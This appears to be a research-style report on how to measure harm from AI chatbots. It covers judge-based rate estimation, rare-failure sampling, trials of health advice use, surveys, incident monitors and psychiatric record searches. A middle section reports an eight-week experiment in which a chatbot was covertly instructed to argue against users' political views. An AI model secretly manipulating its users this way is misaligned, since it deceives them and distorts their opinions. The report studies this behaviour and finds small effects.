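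The method helps less when the judge is poor or the harm is rare. In the Claude example, only three in 10,000 conversations are harmful, but the judge wrongly flags about five. Subtracting its average error would add more noise than its labels remove. An improved version called PPI++ gives the judge's labels less weight when they are less informative, so with a very poor judge the estimate depends almost entirely on the experts' labels.

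*The RAT* (2026), a paper on testing systems that search documents before answering, found that adding 5,000 judge labels to 200 human labels narrowed the confidence interval only slightly, from 9.4 percentage points to 8.0. The gain was small because the judge raised so many false alarms.

With very few expert labels, it can help to set limits on the judge's error rates. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) use the expert labels to set a plausible range for each error rate, then find the failure rate that best fits all the data within those ranges. A version that groups answers by the judge's confidence had up to about 30% lower mean squared error than the best alternative they tested. The method introduces some bias if the ranges are wrong. For harms that involve value judgements, such as those in mental health, *Augmenting Human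 Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) argues that expert ratings should remain the standard.

Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference gives a biased estimate if harm is more common in the expert-labelled sample than in the main sample. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both samples. A team that has added extra harmful answers to its expert sample should therefore use Rogan–Gladen or reweight the sample. But sensitivity may also differ between the samples, because a judge could catch 90% of the glaring errors in a test set and only half of the subtle ones in real use.

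### Answers from the same user or about the same question

The margins above assume that answers are independent. But harmful answers cluster, so the estimated rate is less precise than the sample size suggests. Suppose a team labels 2,000 answers, 20 from each of 100 users, and the labels for the same user have a correlation of 0.1. The sample is as informative as 2,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.1) ≈ 690 independent answers. For a 5% rate, the margin grows from 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points.

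A team can avoid this by drawing one answer per user. If it wants a rate per answer, it has to weight each sampled answer by the number of answers that user received. Otherwise, someone who received two answers would count as much as someone who received 200.

The alternative is to keep all the answers and use a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. The team draws 100 users at random from its sample, allowing repeats, and calculates the rate from all their answers. It repeats this thousands of times to see how much the rate varies. Drawing individual answers instead would break up the clusters and make the interval too narrow. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends resampling in a way that matches the design of the test. When two models answer the same questions, for example, their answers to each question should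 stay together.

In the same way, a team that has asked each question several times, as the ChatGPT Health audit did, should resample whole questions.

### Matching the sample to the people who use the model

Weighting can correct for known differences between volunteers and a model's other users. Suppose 80% of a volunteer panel is under 40, compared with 60% of all users. If 1% of answers to people under 40 are harmful and 3% of answers to older people are, the panel's raw rate is 1.4%. Weighting each age group by its share of all users raises the estimate to 1.8%.

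This works only if the older volunteers receive harmful answers about as often as other older users do.

Very unequal weights also reduce precision. If 900 answers each represent 100 conversations and another 100 answers each represent 10,000, the full sample of 1,000 is about as informative as 119 equally weighted answers. Pinterest's dashboards show this smaller number, called the effective sample size, next to their estimates.

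### Groups that an average hides

An overall rate can fall while a vulnerable group gets worse advice. Suppose 2% of health questions come from people who take insulin. The current model gives harmful answers to 5% of their questions and 0.1% of everyone else's, for an overall rate of 0.20%. A new model raises the rate for insulin users to 6% and lowers it to 0.05% for everyone else. The overall rate falls to 0.17%, so a developer that published only that rate would report an improvement of about 15%.

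A random sample of 10,000 health answers would include only about 200 for insulin users, and their 5% rate would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. For a margin of one point, the team would need the 1,825 answers from the first table, which would take a random sample of about 91,000. Oversampling the group and using weights to calculate the overall rate would require labeling far fewer answers.

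The team should choose its groups before it looks at the results. If it tests 20 unrelated groups and none has really changed, it has about a 64% chance of finding at least one apparently significant change. Dobi and colleagues calculate rates by country and by the age of the content from a single daily sample. This saves labels but makes it easy to keep testing groups until one seems to have changed.

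### Failures too rare to sample

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers failures with probabilities from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Researchers can estimate such probabilities by splitting the failure into more common steps. If one answer in 100 starts to go wrong, one in 100 of those gets worse, and one in 100 of those becomes dangerous, the chance of a dangerous answer is one in a million. Researchers can measure each step with a few thousand samples if they have a good way to score how close an answer is to failing.

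Importance sampling makes the failure more common, then corrects the estimate for the increase. Angell and colleagues steer a model towards harmful answers and weight each one by how much less likely the original model was to write it. If the steered model writes a particular dangerous answer once in 100 tries and the original would write it once in a million, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure.

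Importance sampling can miss failures that the steered model rarely produces, so *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gets two estimates from the same batch of answers. In one illustration, 124 of the steered model's 1,024 answers were failures. The main estimate extends the trend in the failure rate back to the original model, assuming that the logarithm of the rate follows a straight line. The importance-sampling estimate doesn't need that assumption, so a large gap between the two is a warning that at least one may be wrong.

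*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model. It checks partly written answers and devotes more of its sampling to those that seem likely to end in a failure.

These methods could reveal a danger that no random sample would contain, but false alarms are an even bigger problem for importance sampling than for ordinary sampling. A dangerous answer might have a weight of one ten-thousandth, while an ordinary answer that the judge wrongly flags might have a weight of about one. That one mistake would count as much as 10,000 dangerous answers, so people should check the flagged answers with the largest weights.

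The estimates also usually describe how a model responds to given questions, but the everyday rate depends on how often people ask those questions too. If one message in 100,000 asks a certain question, and the model answers it dangerously once in 1,000 tries, then one message in 100 million gets a dangerous answer. At 18 billion messages a week, that is 180 dangerous answers a week. If the team has underestimated how common the question is by a factor of ten, the true number is 1,800, however precisely the team measured the model's responses.

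Williams and colleagues suggest extending deployment simulation to rare failures by oversampling conversations likely to cause them, then correcting for it. They warn that this could miss failures caused by a new model's new abilities, because people's conversations with the old model may never trigger them. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy", so developers should treat these estimates as rough guides.

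### Comparing models with one judge

A judge can grade one model much more accurately than another. Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on exam questions with known answers, so their true accuracy could be calculated. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw labels from one judge, Mistral Large, made it look 12.7 points less accurate.

The Rogan–Gladen correction made the error worse when Fiedler used the same sensitivity and specificity for both models. It put Gemma 33 points behind Qwen (confidence interval 19 to 49 points). The judge was barely better than chance at grading Gemma's biology answers and moderately good at grading Qwen's. PPI++, with separate human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at about 15 points.

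A developer comparing a new model with an old one therefore needs expert labels for both. Otherwise, a new model that makes subtler mistakes could seem safer only because the judge catches fewer of them.

### Signs of a bad estimate

- The report gives no denominator, or announces a percentage fall with no starting rate.
- Nobody tested the judge at the prevalence it has to measure. A judge that is 95% accurate on a test set where half the answers are harmful may seem reliable. If it has the same error rates in real use and only 0.1% of answers are harmful, it will raise more than 50 false alarms for every real case it catches.
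- The judge or its instructions changed between model versions. OpenAI's graders changed after GPT-5's release, so Williams and colleagues recalculated that model's scores on challenging prompts before comparing them with later ones. A developer that can't do this should not present the difference as a trend.
- The report announces a small difference without an interval. If the rate falls from 0.10% to 0.09% in samples of 100,000 answers each, the margin on the difference is about 0.027 percentage points. The true rate could have fallen by more than a third or risen by about a sixth, even if every label was correct.

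## Testing what people do with the answers

Whether a model's advice helps or harms people depends partly on what they tell the model and whether they understand and follow the advice. The person with the swollen calf might never mention the flight, leaving the model little reason to suspect a clot. Or the model might list a clot as the third of four possible causes, and the person might settle on the first, a strain. To find out how often people are harmed, researchers have to measure what people believe or do after talking to the model.

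Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people, 63 of whom had used a chatbot for health information. About 48% of the 63 reported following the advice and 19% reported checking it elsewhere, both lower shares than for search engines. But people can misremember or misreport what they did. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that experiments on trust in symptom chatbots mostly recorded what people intended to do.

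*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* directly recorded how urgently participants thought a patient needed care, before and after they consulted a symptom-checking app called Ada. When participants had been right and the app gave wrong advice, they kept their original answer in 21 of 29 cases. When they had been wrong and the app gave correct advice, they switched to the right answer in only 63 of 170 cases.

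### A basic trial

Researchers could run a trial like the following to test whether a chatbot makes people with a possible blood clot more likely to get care in time.

1. They recruit people who resemble the chatbot's users and assign each one at random to the chatbot or to a comparison condition, which is whatever people would have used without it, such as a web search.
2. Everyone reads the same description of a sore, swollen calf and looks for help in their own words.
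3. Everyone chooses what to do from a fixed list that runs from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors have agreed on the right choice in advance.
4. The researchers compare the share of people in each group who chose correctly.

Random assignment matters because people who choose to use chatbots differ from those who don't. Yun and Bickmore found that chatbot users tend to be younger, for example, and younger people may make different health decisions whatever they read. The comparison condition matters because, without it, if 43% of chatbot users choose correctly, the chatbot could have helped them, hurt them or made no difference.

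### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports the best-known trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best of five courses of action for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

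Participants in three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they already knew. Each participant handled up to two scenarios, choosing a course of action and naming the conditions they had considered. The researchers collected responses until every group had given 600. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

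| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model working alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one when talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model working alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

The people using these models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time. The control group did so more than 40% of the time, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. The difference was statistically significant. About 43% of all responses gave the right course of action, and the control group did not differ significantly from any of the chatbot groups. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

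The chatbots may still have had an effect, even though the difference wasn't significant. With 600 responses per group, the trial could easily have missed a difference of a few percentage points. The scoring was also strict. Going to an emergency department when urgent primary care would have been enough counted as just as wrong as staying at home with a brain haemorrhage.

### Where the conversations broke down

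Averaged over the three models, a relevant condition appeared in 95% of cases when the model worked alone, in 69% of its conversations with participants, and in under 35% of participants' final answers. The larger drop came between the conversations and the final answers, when participants left out relevant conditions the model had given them.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out what went wrong. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and only seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a reprint of a *New York Times* article, describes someone who told a model about severe stomach pains lasting an hour but left out details such as the pain's location. The model suggested indigestion, but the scenario was about gallstones.

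The models themselves made some of the errors. One model gave a British participant part of a US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. In another case, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o in similar words. It told one to seek emergency care and the other to rest in a dark room. The person who got the right advice had said the headache was sudden and their worst ever, an important sign of a haemorrhage. But both had mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which should have been enough for an urgent warning.

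The second loss is harder to explain from the transcripts. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did little better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. A doctor grading these conversations would have found the right condition in most of them and might have passed answers that left the participant no better informed.

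### Old models and healthy participants

The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models were well out of date when the paper appeared. An OpenAI spokesperson told the *Times* that the company had retired the model used in the study and that newer models make far fewer mistakes in potentially urgent situations. The spokesperson also said that current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question.

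Newer models probably do give better answers. On a different set of cases, the six newer models that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested without users scored 81.8% for urgency, compared with an average of 56.3% for the models in the Oxford trial. Follow-up questions should also reduce the first loss by drawing out missing symptoms. They do less to reduce the second loss, in which people saw the right suggestion but didn't use it. OpenAI's figures measure its models' behaviour, not whether people now make better decisions.

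Ethan Goh, who leads a research network on medical AI at Stanford, also objected that people may talk to a chatbot differently about made-up symptoms than about their own. The participants received £2.25 each and had nothing to lose by choosing badly. Someone in real pain might write more, ask more questions and read the reply more carefully. Or they might be too frightened to do any of this, and they wouldn't have a doctor's written summary of their symptoms. The control group was also given made-up symptoms, so the objection applies more to the 43% figure than to the comparison between groups.

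Repeating the trial with current models is the obvious response to both objections, but nobody appears to have published a repeat with a search-engine control group. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* compared the chatbot DeepSeek with a search engine among 6,360 people. It finished in July 2025, but its results don't appear to be public. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, which is still recruiting, compares a standard chatbot with one designed to prevent the failures seen in earlier trials.

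### Simulated users

Trials with people are slow, so developers often have a language model play the user. Bean and colleagues tested this by replacing their participants with simulated patients in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time.

The simulated patients were also too alike, so ten provided little more information than one. Each combination of scenario and model had ten simulated patients, and in 26 of the 30 combinations either all ten chose the right course of action or none did. When a scenario was easy for simulated patients, people found it only slightly easier to choose what to do and no easier to name the condition.

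Simulated users have similar faults outside medicine. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 of them with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start, complained less when things went wrong, and often rated the result more generously. A developer can still use them to find faults cheaply, but a low failure rate with cooperative simulated users is weak evidence that the rate will be low with real people.

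### Trials that found a benefit

In the self-triage trial, Ada raised the share of correct decisions from 53.2% to 64.5%. ChatGPT left the share almost unchanged, at 54.8% before and 54.2% after. After using ChatGPT, people recognised fewer of the cases that needed only self-care (8.1%, down from 16.3%) but more of the emergencies (90.9%, up from 68.2%), though the rise for emergencies could be due to chance. If that rise is real, ChatGPT made people more cautious, which would lead to some unnecessary appointments but prevent some deaths. A trial that reports only overall accuracy would treat an unnecessary appointment and a missed emergency as equally bad.

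Ada probably did better partly because symptom checkers like it interview the user, while ChatGPT mostly lets the user lead. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested interviewing on a much larger scale at Google. The study randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users, who described their own symptoms, to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini. One version let the user lead, and the other four were designed to gather more information. Diagnostic accuracy was 27.6% higher on average with those four. A diagnosis counted as accurate if the right condition was among the chatbot's top five.

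This is good evidence from people with real symptoms that chatbots should ask more questions, but it isn't evidence about harm, because the trial had no search group and measured the chatbot's diagnoses rather than what people did next. Breda and colleagues could also check those diagnoses only for the 1,228 participants who reported one from a clinician. That group probably excludes anyone who never saw a doctor because the chatbot wrongly reassured them.

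Training also seems to matter. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Medical students know which symptoms to mention and can recognise a good suggestion, both of which Bean and colleagues' participants found difficult. Results from clinicians or students therefore may not hold for the public.

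### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Researchers can run similar trials to measure how much chatbots mislead people about politics. Most of these trials involve one short conversation with a chatbot that is trying to persuade. For example, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. This suggests that a company could change many people's opinions by secretly instructing its chatbot to argue for one side.

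*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested that directly. The researchers built a chatbot service similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in three US states. After four weeks of use, they randomly assigned 3,160 of the participants to three groups.

In the covert group, the chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end of the eight weeks, one of these two groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income, while the other and the covert group had a conversation about an unrelated subject.

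| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
| Shift on a three-question scale | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's opinions vary. The covert effect is so small that the researchers could barely detect it, and only on the three-question scale.

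In a separate experiment, one conversation with either of the two models behind the service was persuasive enough to shift people's opinions about basic income by more than half a standard deviation.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it, and the covert chatbot did poorly at both. Only a third of the group had encountered the subject of basic income in the first five weeks, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service. Even then, the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. The researchers estimate that the effect on people who received the intended argument was about 0.068 standard deviations, twice the average for the whole group but only a fifth of the effect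 of the open conversation.

So low exposure accounts for a factor of about two in the tenfold gap, which leaves a factor of five to explain. One likely cause is that the covert messages were short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open condition.

Timing probably contributed too. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while people in the covert group might have last read about basic income weeks earlier. In an earlier test in the same study, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. If the open conversation's effect faded at the same rate, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.22, still more than six times the covert effect.

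### From a short test to everyday use

A short persuasion test measures how much a persuasive conversation changes the opinions of people who have one. To estimate the effect on all users, researchers also need to know how many people have such a conversation and how long its effect lasts. Suppose one conversation moves opinion by 21 percentage points, 1% of users have one, and 60% of the effect remains at election time. The average shift across all users is then 21 × 0.01 × 0.6, or about 0.13 percentage points. Applying the 21 points to every user would overestimate the effect by a factor of more than 150.

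The 1% is invented, but political conversations do seem to be rare. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and that about 0.01% were requests for a voting recommendation.

A company could have a larger effect than their trial found, because the trial's instructions were deliberately restrained and a company could also train its model to be more persuasive. But a more forceful chatbot would be easier to notice. Even with the restrained version, people in the covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. In other ways the trial made persuasion easier than usual, since the researchers chose an issue on which few people have firm views and paid participants to have at least ten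 conversations a week.

Tests of health advice shouldn't be discounted in the same way, because people who ask about their health bring up the subject themselves, whereas the covert chatbot had to wait for an opening. Many of these people also want an answer they can act on. A short test of health advice may therefore be a better guide to everyday effects, if its questions resemble the ones people ask.

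### Wellbeing over months

Loneliness and dependence can take longer to develop than a mistaken belief, so they need longer studies. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a trial at several institutions that compared students who had Flourish, a wellbeing app, with a control group. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, but significantly faster among students who had the app. Without the control group, the researchers might have credited Flourish with the whole fall, much of which would have happened anyway. The app was designed to improve wellbeing, so the result may not apply to a general-purpose chatbot.

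*Living with AI Companions* (2026) reached a less encouraging result by following people who already used chatbots socially. Those who used them most intensively at the start were more likely to still be using them at the follow-up (an odds ratio of 1.95, so the odds roughly doubled with each step up in intensity). Sustained companionship use predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because these people spent less time with other people. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to use a chatbot, so the chatbots may not have caused the decline. People who were already losing touch with their friends may have turned to chatbots for company. Asking a random half of regular users to stop for a month would test cause and effect better.

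### Net harm

Suppose a trial finds that a model misleads 3% of its users and web search misleads 5% of the control group. Among 1,000 people, the model would mislead 30 and search would mislead 50, so the model's net effect compared with search is 20 fewer people misled.

The 30 people misled by the model may not be among the 50 misled by search. If search would also have misled all 30, switching to the model makes nobody worse off. If search would have given all 30 the right answer, switching misleads them and helps 50 others. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from the trial results, because each person used only one source.

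The model could also mislead fewer people than search but do more harm. For example, it might mislead 30 people while search misleads 50. If one in five of the model's errors is dangerous, compared with one in 25 for search, the model endangers six people and search endangers two. A trial should therefore record how serious each error was as well as how many people were misled.

People may also ask a chatbot questions they would never have searched for, and the fair comparison for those questions is with not asking anyone. If the 1,000 people each ask the model a second question and it again misleads 3% of them, the total rises to 60, more than the 50 whom search misled. But if 8% would have held a mistaken belief without asking, the model still leaves fewer people misled on the second question.

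The comparison condition is changing, because a control group that uses a search engine in 2026 will often read one of Google's AI Overviews. Comparing a chatbot with this kind of search is right for someone deciding whether to open ChatGPT or Google. To measure the effect of AI as a whole, researchers would need a control group that saw no AI answers.

In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Rebecca Payne, the trial's lead doctor, warned that asking a language model about symptoms can be dangerous. The trial supports this, since a real patient with a brain haemorrhage who rested in a dark room could have died. But it doesn't show that chatbots are more dangerous than the alternatives, because people in the control group chose the wrong course of action about as often.

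Measuring net harm takes a large trial. If 3% of people were misled in one group and 5% in the other, researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one in ten misled people were injured, the injury rates would be 0.3% and 0.5%, and researchers would need about 15,600 people in each group. This is partly why trials usually measure decisions and beliefs instead of injuries.

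## Looking for harm in surveys, incident reports and health records

A trial that counts injuries may need tens of thousands of participants, so researchers also look for harm among people who have already used chatbots. They can survey the public, collect published cases or search patients' medical notes. A survey includes people who report no harm as well as those who do, but it relies on them knowing that something went wrong. Case reports and medical notes can document an injury in detail, but they rarely show how many other people asked a chatbot the same thing and were not harmed.

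### What people report in surveys

*Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports on a survey of more than 5,500 US adults that Gallup and West Health ran from October to December 2025. Of those who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, 14% said its advice had led them to skip a healthcare visit. The question asked whether they "did not go see a healthcare provider you otherwise would have seen" (West Health-Gallup, *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*).

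The polling company Focaldata surveyed 2,093 UK adults in March 2026 for King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026). KFF (2026) polled 1,343 US adults in February and March.

| Survey | Who answered | Question, shortened | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| West Health-Gallup | 2,407 US adults | Did AI advice lead you to skip a visit in the past 30 days? | 14% yes |
| Raynes and Maese | US adults who used AI for health in the past 30 days | Did AI recommend anything you believed was unsafe? | 11% yes |
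| King's College London | 866 UK adults who had used a chatbot for health | Have you ever decided against professional advice because of something a chatbot said? | 21% yes |
| King's College London | The same 866 | Is your own use good or bad for your physical health? | 59% good, 10% bad |
| KFF | 407 US adults who used AI for physical health in the past year | Did you later follow up with a doctor? | 58% yes |

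KFF's result is the least informative about harm, because many of the people who didn't follow up may never have planned to see a doctor. Gallup's question is better because it covers only visits people would otherwise have made, but someone who stayed at home with a cold and someone who stayed at home with a blood clot would both answer yes. However, 76% of health users in the King's College London survey said a chatbot had encouraged them to seek professional advice.

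Gallup estimates that its 14% represents 14 million US adults, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures. That estimate implies about 100 million recent users, but the survey found that only 25% of adults had ever used AI for health. That is roughly 67 million people, and 14% of them would be about 9 million.

### Why people misreport harm

People forget things, especially visits they didn't make. They also remember older events as more recent than they were, which inflates answers about the past 30 days. If a random 14% of users skipped a visit each month, about 84% would skip at least one within a year. But King's College London found that only 21% had ever decided against professional advice. Misdating could explain some of the gap, though the same people may also skip visits repeatedly, and the two countries have very different health systems.

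Surveys produce false alarms, just as LLM judges do. If a chatbot has injured one in 1,000 of its health users, and 1% of people tick "yes" by mistake, then 866 respondents would include about one with a real injury and nine who wrongly ticked "yes".

The larger problem is that surveys, like approval ratings, miss people who still believe a wrong answer, and they can't include anyone who died. The 11% who received advice they thought was unsafe had at least suspected a problem, and some may have been wrong to distrust the advice. In KFF's poll, 92% of people who used AI for their physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers. Ann John, a professor, observed in the Academy of Medical Sciences' *health misinformation difficult to spot, dangerous and a risk mainly to others* that people also tend to see health misinformation as something that happens to others.

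Some of the most alarming survey results are also the hardest to interpret. Global News reported a Canadian Medical Association survey in which people who followed AI health advice were five times more likely to report a bad effect on their health. That could mean 5% of them compared with 1% of other people, or 50% compared with 10%. People who follow a chatbot's advice may also be sicker than those who don't, or less able to see a doctor. In CP24's *False online health information prompts doctors to intervene, survey finds* (2026), the association's president, Margot Burnell, described a fivefold increase in the risk of "reporting self-harm" among people who follow online advice. If she meant the same result, "self-harm" makes it sound far more serious than a bad effect on health.

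Doctors can recognise harm that patients miss, but surveys of doctors measure the share of doctors who have seen harm rather than the share of patients harmed. The association also surveyed 645 physicians in April 2026. According to McGill University's *Expert* (2026), a notice to journalists, 97% had intervened to prevent or deal with harm after a patient followed false online health information, including advice from AI. A doctor could answer yes after seeing one such patient. If each doctor sees 2,000 patients a year, 97% of doctors would see at least one case in that time even if only one patient in 570 were affected. The question also covered all false health information online, so the result can't show how many of the cases involved a chatbot.

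A better survey would rely less on people's own judgement of harm. Researchers could ask respondents what the chatbot advised, what they did next, and whether a clinician later told them something different. With permission, researchers could check some answers against the chat and the medical record.

### Counting incidents from the news

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor gathers cases.

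1. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these events a day involve AI.
2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where AI led to actual harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could.
3. The models classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label.
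4. Another model writes a summary, rates the severity and merges duplicates.

The OECD says in one place that it finds about 10 incidents and hazards a day, and in another that it finds about 30. It acknowledges that these are probably only a subset of all cases, and it doesn't independently verify the news reports.

The AI Incident Database relies more on people. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors group reports about the same event.

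Entries in either collection can represent very different amounts of harm. OECD's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Frequently Give Inaccurate Medical Advice* covers the Penn State competition, which the monitor labels a hazard because nobody was reported hurt. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) is a single entry for a Danish study that found 38 patients with apparent harm. According to that entry's AI-written explanation, chatbot use "has directly led to" worsening conditions and even suicides, but the Danish researchers said they had not shown a direct causal link.

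Dividing the number of entries in a news-based incident monitor by the number of chatbot users would not give a rate of harm, because nobody knows what share of cases reaches the news. News outlets are more likely to report a poisoning with an unusual cause than a missed blood clot that looks like bad luck. Suppose a monitor lists 50 injuries in one year and 100 in the next. Chatbots may have become more dangerous, twice as many people may have used them, or editors may have become more interested in the subject. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sensibly treats its data as a record of media coverage, tracking which of 14 themes gain or lose attention relative to the others.

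Complaints on social media aren't selected by journalists, but they are still selected in other ways. In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots and found that unreliable performance was the most common complaint. But they collected top-ranking posts, which favours stories that other users enjoyed or agreed with, and their percentages are shares of complaints rather than shares of all chatbot use.

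### The man who replaced salt with bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes what is probably the best-documented physical injury linked to a chatbot. A 60-year-old man came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He grew more paranoid, began to hallucinate and tried to escape, and doctors held him involuntarily. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the upper limit of the normal range. He recovered over three weeks in hospital.

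A man had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was bad for him and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

The case shows that bromide poisoned him and that a chatbot's answer could plausibly lead to a serious injury. The evidence that ChatGPT contributed is much weaker. His doctors never saw the conversation and had to guess from the timing that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. He recalled reading that bromide can replace chloride, but the doctors thought the answer probably concerned other purposes, such as cleaning. If he asked about cleaning, the answer may have been correct.

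The doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, and its answer included bromide. It noted that context mattered but gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. This answer makes the man's account more believable but can't show what ChatGPT told him. No one can know what he would have done without ChatGPT, either. He already distilled his own water, followed an extremely restrictive diet and wanted to experiment on himself.

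One case also isn't enough to estimate a rate. The AI Incident Database lists it as Incident 1166, with five reports, so anyone counting reports would count this man five times. When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, a spokesperson pointed to terms telling users not to rely on its services for diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI could learn more by searching its logs for people who asked how to replace salt or chloride, then counting how many of the answers suggested bromide without a warning.

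### Searching patients' notes

Hospitals record injuries that never reach the news. In the largest published search, Søren Dinesen Østergaard's team looked through the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. The team searched for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", including misspellings such as "ChatGBT", and found 181 notes about 126 patients, according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*. Two researchers read the notes independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged that chatbot use had potentially harmed 38 patients, most often by worsening delusions (11 cases).

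The 38 cases are 0.07% of all 54,000 patients, whether or not they used a chatbot. If only a tenth of the patients used one, the rate of harm among users would be 0.7%. If staff had also recorded only one in ten of the harmful cases, it would be 7%. But some of the 38 might have deteriorated anyway, which would lower these rates. Dividing 38 by the 126 patients whose notes mention chatbots gives 30%, which is probably far too high, because staff have more reason to write about a chatbot when it seems to be causing trouble.

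Østergaard thinks the 38 cases are a small fraction of the total. He may be right, since clinicians can't record chatbot use they don't know about. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, notes that even patients who mention using a chatbot may not disclose what they told it. But Østergaard attributes part of the rise in records of chatbot use to growing awareness among staff, so the trend doesn't measure how fast harm is increasing.

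A second search, at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, looked for "AI psychosis", an informal term for delusions that appear or worsen with chatbot use. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* covers records from December 2022 to April 2026. It found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI.

| Raters' judgement | Patients |
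| --- | --- |
| AI psychosis | 28 |
| Neutral use of AI | 17 |
| Delusions about AI, with no record of the patient talking to one | 28 |

A simple keyword count would have grouped all 73 together, including people who believed an AI was controlling them but may never have used a chatbot. Of the 28 with AI psychosis, 17 were in their first psychotic episode. The raters thought AI had mainly amplified an existing problem in 18 of the 28.

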